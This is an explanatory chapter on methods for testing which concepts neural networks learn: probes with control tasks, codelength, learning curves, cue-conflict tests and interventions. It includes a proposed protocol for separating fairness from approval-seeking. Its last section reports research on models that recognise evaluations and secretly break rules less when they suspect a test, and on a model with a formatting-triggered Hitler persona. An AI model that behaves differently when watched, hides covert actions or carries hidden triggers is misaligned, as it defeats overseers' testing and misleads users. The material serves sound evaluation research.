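A probe tests whether a network represents a concept. But a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling of its training examples if the activations preserve the input, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early pretrained language network. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words.

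| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones. Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a network looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

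*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. The method imagines sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send if the probe gives it probability $p$. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any prediction, then both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. The codelength is the total number of bits, and it is short when the probe learns the concept from few examples.

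Encoding 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without any learning. If a probe needs 100 labels before it gives every correct answer a probability of 95%, the total is about 167 bits. If another probe needs 800, the total is about 815 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still had a shorter codelength, at 173,000 bits against 302,000 for the random tags. Voita and Titov found that codelength changed little across ten probe settings, while accuracy comparisons depended on the setting.

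Both methods still need a well-chosen control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. It doesn't show that the concept is absent.

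A probe's control should test for whatever shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

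Testing a probe against random labels won't reveal a confound in the real ones. If every fair division in a dataset is also equal, a probe for fairness may be highly selective even though it detects only equal numbers. Ruling this out requires data in which some fair divisions are unequal.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Lovering and colleagues give an example from earlier work on BERT, a pretrained language network. Probes could recover who did what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy. Yet after supervised fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In 90% of the fine-tuning pairs with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did imply the second.

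### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training. A researcher can compare the curve for a target concept with the curve for a similar control concept to see whether the network has a head start on the target.

*Learnability and semantic universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2019) examines whether monotone meanings, such as those of "many" and "few", are easier to learn than others. "Many" is upward monotone: if many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. "Few" is downward monotone: if few people ride a bike to work, then few people ride a heavy bike to work. "An even number of" is neither, because adding or removing one cyclist can make a true sentence false. Linguists have proposed that simple words of the same kind as "many" and "few" are monotone in every language, and ease of learning might explain why.

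In one experiment described in *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), researchers used supervised learning to train a recurrent neural network to judge whether sentences were true. They compared the quantifiers "at least 4" and "at most 3", which are monotone, with "at least 6 or at most 2", which isn't. The network could learn all three but reliably learned the monotone ones faster. The non-monotone quantifier also has two thresholds instead of one, so it may have taken longer to learn because it is more complex, not because it isn't monotone. Later work helps a little by comparing many quantifiers. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes a graded measure of monotonicity, and *Cognitive Thermometers* reports that quantifiers with higher scores are easier to learn.

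The network showed no such preference for conservativity, another property that simple determiners seem to share. A determiner is conservative if the truth of a sentence such as "every student passed" depends only on the students and which of them passed. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had expected this result from their set-up. Children may differ from the network. In a 2012 experiment by Hunter and Lidz, four- and five-year-olds had significant success in learning a made-up conservative determiner meaning "not all", but none showed that they had learned a non-conservative one meaning "not only". A concept that is hard for one learner can therefore be no harder than its control for another.

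*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones. The researchers altered English text in ways that no human language allows, for instance by shuffling the words or reversing part of each sentence. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to predict text in each language, with five random seeds per language.

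Each family of languages had its own control. In one family, a marker showed whether a verb was singular or plural. The control language put the marker right after the verb, while the impossible versions put it four words or four tokens later. The models learned every control language best, but the overall scores in this family hardly differed because they averaged over all the text, most of which is the same in all three versions. When the researchers measured only how well the models predicted the marker, the control had a consistent advantage.

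Critics dispute what these controls show. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, argues that the most significant comparison is confounded. A marker right after the verb is also at a fixed distance from it (zero), so the control rule doesn't require any knowledge of phrases. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that models learn some impossible languages easily, and that the ones they struggle to learn are just more complex or more random. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that without a measure of how impossible a language is, ranking the altered languages is arbitrary.

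The result also depends on which languages researchers test. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. It usually learned the real and altered versions about equally easily, and sometimes learned the altered one more easily. The choice of language affected the scores much more than the alteration did. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise finds that learning behaviour doesn't separate real from impossible languages in comparisons across languages.

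Reward-based training adds coverage as another confound, so a fair comparison needs target and control behaviours that the model already produces about equally often.

### Cue-conflict tests

A cue-conflict test, such as the one that moved the coin in CoinRun, shows which of two concepts governs a network's behaviour. The test makes sense only if the network represents both concepts, as *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) points out. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on data that fit a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. They concluded that models can learn to prefer the grammatical rule from pretraining, but only with abundant data, and that models learn to represent such features long before they prefer them.

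Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict the outcome of these tests. They paired a target feature that always determined the right label with a spurious feature that usually accompanied it. They used codelength to measure how easy each feature was to extract, and varied the evidence, meaning the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appeared without the target.

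In an artificial task, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to extract, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contained the spurious feature without the target. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, it was much harder to extract, with a codelength about a thousand times that of the spurious feature. The network then kept relying on the spurious feature even when a large share of the examples contained it without the target.

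Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned five models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was subject-verb agreement and the spurious feature was sentence length. For each pair, they recorded the lowest level of evidence at which a model performed almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the less evidence the models needed, with rank correlations between −0.50 and −0.82. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when it was the only one available, so their failures came from competition with the spurious feature.

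As a practical standard, a model represents a concept well enough if the concept is as easy to extract as the surface features of the text. The network may then need little or no extra evidence to use it. Lovering and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to prefer a feature. Showing this would require changing how extractable a feature is and seeing whether the model's preference changes too. They also tested only one spurious feature at a time, and real data contain many.

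The same relationship appears in reward-based training. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train GPT-2 to write positive text about films when the prompt contained a target feature and negative text otherwise. Across three tasks with increasingly hard-to-extract targets, the share of counterexamples needed for high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature rose from 1% to 5% to 50%.

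A model can pass a cue-conflict test without using the target feature, as may have happened in the hardest of these tasks. The target feature concerned the whitespace in the prompt, and with many counterexamples the model may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt contained. That would explain why it did well on the conflict cases, where the prompt had only the spurious feature and negative text was right, while its reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features, where positive text was right. Researchers therefore need to test every combination of the two cues, including the target alone, which never appeared in training here. On target-only prompts, more counterexamples led to higher reward in one of Cruz and colleagues' tasks, but in most of the others the model didn't seem to learn the right response.

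Extractability may also predict less about modern reward training than these correlations suggest. The models were small, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that hadn't learned a good policy, so their results describe which feature a successful run uses but not how often training fails.

### Interventions on activations

Researchers can test more directly whether a network uses a concept by changing its activations and observing its output. Kallini and colleagues did this with their verb markers. They ran a model on the opening of a sentence with a singular subject, and on the same opening with a plural one. They then copied activations from the plural run into the singular run, one layer and position at a time, and checked whether the model now assigned a higher probability to the plural marker than to the singular one.

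In all three languages, copying worked at the subject's position up to about the third layer, and at the last word before the marker in later layers. The models had learned the counting rules with the same internal arrangement as the natural rule. They developed this arrangement sooner in the control language, where copying worked almost every time after about 1,500 training steps.

A whole set of activations carries much more than one concept, so swapping it shows where the relevant information is but not what it represents. A narrower intervention changes only the component along the direction a probe found, as Fein and colleagues did when they removed the hedging direction from reward models. The network may still use the concept even if the output doesn't change, since it may store a second copy elsewhere. If the output does change, the researcher should check that an equally large change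 in a random direction doesn't have the same effect, because a large enough disturbance can alter almost any answer.

### Random seeds and retraining

The colour-versus-shape study found that a new random seed can change which concept a network learns, so more test questions can't compensate for too few training runs. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 0.83 for a model trained on natural language, against 1.63 and 1.81 for models trained on two impossible languages. The differences are large, but each loss comes from a single model, which the paper acknowledges rules out formal statistical inference. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing in total and about an hour per experiment, which is enough for one run on each of their 81 datasets (nine in each of nine languages).

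If one run in five learns the rival concept, five runs will all learn the intended concept about 33% of the time, and twenty runs will do so about 1% of the time. Even if all twenty runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Runs that start from the same pretrained model share whatever that model learned, so they don't show what would happen with a different one.

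To test whether a concept lasts, researchers can borrow from experiments on extinction, the decline of a learned response when the outcome stops following the cue. After extinction, the response often returns following a rest or in a different place, and animals usually relearn it faster than they first learned it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not account for this retained learning because it treats extinction as unlearning, with the cue's strength falling to zero.

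To test how lasting a learned concept is, researchers have to train the model on something else, such as unrelated tasks or rewards for a rival concept. Withholding the reward isn't enough, because a network trained by policy gradients learns nothing when all its answers earn the same reward. After the new training, researchers can measure how quickly the intended behaviour declined, whether it survives in contexts that the new training didn't cover, and how much training restores it.

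Fast relearning does not prove that a concept lay dormant, though, because the model may just be producing the behaviour more often when relearning starts. If the behaviour occurred 1% of the time before any training and still occurs 5% of the time after the retraining, the policy gradient will initially restore it almost five times as fast as it first appeared. The comparison model should therefore start with the same rate of the behaviour.

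### Evaluating what training generalises to

Lovering and colleagues could list both features in advance, but for broad traits such as honesty or malice, researchers often don't know which concepts a dataset might teach. In 2025 Daniel Tan proposed "generalisation-propensity evaluations", which measure which policy a language model tends to learn when several would achieve a similar loss.

Each evaluation pairs a narrow training signal with a test for a trait outside the training cases. Tan's main example is emergent misalignment, where the training signal could be insecure code and the test could be ordinary questions whose answers reveal malice. Researchers would run many such pairs on a model to build something like a personality profile. They would then repeat the evaluations after changing one part of the training process, for example by filtering the pretraining data, adding character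 training or using inoculation prompts. Tan also wants to know how these changes combine, since a change that works alone might make later training less effective.

One reader objected that inductive bias normally refers to something much more basic than a tendency to scheme. Tan agreed, and said he wanted to study the broad tendencies directly. The evaluations are therefore useful even without a theory connecting malice to parameters and gradients. But the result depends on which trait and dataset are paired. A test for one trait can miss an unexpected generalisation, as a test for malice would have missed the model that behaved as if it lived in the 19th century. And a result for one narrow dataset may not predict the result for another. Training caused misalignment when a quarter of the data was bad health advice, but not when a quarter was insecure code.

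### Fairness against one rater's approval

Suppose developers want an assistant to divide things fairly, but worry that it will learn to recommend whatever the person grading it approves of. The protocol below combines the methods to test for this. Nobody has run it, and its sample sizes and thresholds are reasonable choices that developers should set before training.

**Data.** Each case describes two people who both have a claim to something, such as a bonus, and offers two ways to divide it. The text gives the relevant facts, such as who did the work and what the two had agreed. It also includes a note on what the reviewer thinks should count most, so the model can work out which division the reviewer will approve of. Nine people who don't see the note judge which division is fair, and the developers keep only cases on which at least eight agree. They need 3,000 training cases about bonuses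 and household chores, and 1,000 test cases about inheritances and shared equipment. The fair division should be unequal in half the cases and should appear first in half.

**Evidence.** The panel's judgment always determines the reward. In most training cases the reviewer also prefers the fair division, so fairness and approval earn the same reward. The developers set the share of conflict cases, in which the reviewer prefers the unfair division, to 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% (0, 30, 150 or 600 cases). They train 20 models with different seeds at each level, using the same policy-gradient method and KL penalty throughout.

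**Controls.** Before training, the developers sample 16 answers to each of 200 conflict cases. If fewer than 5% choose the fair division, a later failure could be due to having too few fair answers to reward. They also train 20 models on cases without reviewers' notes, to see how well the method can teach fairness when the rival isn't available. They train another 20 on an arbitrary rule based on the same facts, such as favouring whoever did more work only if the two had no agreement. If models learn fairness no faster than this rule from a similar starting rate, pretraining has given no detectable head start. To check that the test can detect the rival when a model has learned it, they do a final 20 runs in which 20% of the cases are conflicts and agreeing with the reviewer is rewarded.

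| Question | Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the starting model represent fairness? | Linear probe on 2,000 cases in which fairness and approval are independent | Codelength no shorter than for labels shuffled within each kind of case |
| Can the method teach fairness? | 20 runs without notes | Average below 90% fair choices on the test cases |
| Can the test detect the rival? | 20 runs that reward approval | Average below 90% approved choices on conflict cases |
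| Which concept governs behaviour? | 20 runs at each level of evidence, tested on all 1,000 cases with and without conflict | Any run more than five points below the average for runs without notes |
| Do choices depend on fairness? | Swap the fairness component between 300 pairs of cases whose fair divisions differ | No more changed choices than with random directions of the same size |
| Does fairness last? | Fine-tune each successful model on 1,000 unrelated examples | Average fall of more than ten points on conflict cases |

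Before the main runs, the developers should also measure the codelength for the reviewer's approval. If it is much shorter than the codelength for fairness, Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that models will learn to follow the reviewer unless the training data contain many conflict cases. With 0% conflict cases, the reward can't separate the two concepts, so the outcome shows only which one the model learns by default. The runs with higher percentages show how many conflict cases are enough to overcome that default.

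Suppose the runs without notes average 94% and the twenty 5% runs range from 91% to 96% on conflict cases. All twenty pass, and 30 conflict cases may have been too few while 150 were enough. If eighteen runs instead score 93% and two score 12%, the average is still about 85%, but the method has failed because two of the models have learned to follow the reviewer. With 1,000 test cases, the margin of error on a score near 90% is about two points, so random variation in which cases were chosen couldn't explain the two low scores.

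Even a perfect result wouldn't prove that the models had learned fairness, because "choose what most people would call fair" fits the panel's judgements equally well, just as the human simulator fits every answer that people get right. To tell the two concepts apart, the developers would need cases that the panel gets wrong but where someone else knows the fair answer. If the reward comes from a reward model, they should also run the cue-conflict test on that model, since it may already reward what people approve of instead of what is fair.

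### What a failure to learn means

A failed test shows only that one model, trained with one method on one set of data, did not learn the concept. A model's accuracy on 30-bit parity can stay at chance even though the problem is learnable, since feedback on intermediate steps can make such problems easy. Proving that no training could succeed would require an argument like Abel and colleagues' proof that some tasks have no suitable reward, and such proofs hold only under their stated assumptions.

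The controls in the fairness test help narrow down the cause of a failure. If the probe fails, the model may lack the concept or may represent it in a way that a linear probe can't detect. The developers could try a more flexible probe with the same controls, or a larger model. If the probe succeeds but the runs without notes fail, the problem is probably in coverage or in how training searches for a solution. Supervised examples or rewards for intermediate steps might help. If only the runs with notes fail, the model is learning the rival instead of the intended concept, and the obvious remedy is to add more conflict cases.

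Each remedy changes what the developers can claim. If fairness appears only after supervised fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, reward alone hasn't instilled it. The developers should also report the runs that collapsed or never improved. A method that succeeds in all twelve completed runs but collapses in eight others has a success rate of 60%.

### Models that recognise tests

All the behavioural tests rely on a model acting the same way in a test as in use. A model might instead follow one concept when it detects a test and another when it doesn't.

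Current models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that recognising a test can affect behaviour. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to increase this awareness, covert actions became less common, and when they altered it to reduce the awareness, covert actions became more common.

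A high score can therefore hide a problem. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the conflict cases as tests and always chooses fairly in those, but chooses fairly in only 40% of the rest. It scores 88%, but if it almost never suspects a test in real use, it will be fair there only about 40% of the time. Adding more cases of the same kind would make the 88% more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in real use.

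The fairness cases are easy to recognise as tests, because real requests seldom set out two complete options and a reviewer's opinion. The developers could embed the same conflicts in long, untidy conversations based on real ones and see whether the score falls. They could also train a probe to detect whether the model represents its situation as a test, then suppress the direction it finds during the conflict cases. If fair choices become rarer, and suppressing random directions has no such effect, the original score depended partly on the model recognising the test. If nothing changes, the result is less conclusive, because the probe may have missed part of what the model uses to recognise tests.

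Some conditional behaviour doesn't depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. Betley and colleagues' model adopted Hitler's persona only in response to unusual formatting, so it would have seemed like an ordinary assistant in any test without that formatting. No set of test cases can cover every possible trigger. Developers who know what the training data contained can at least test the formats, dates and names in it, and the contexts in which the reward followed a different rule.
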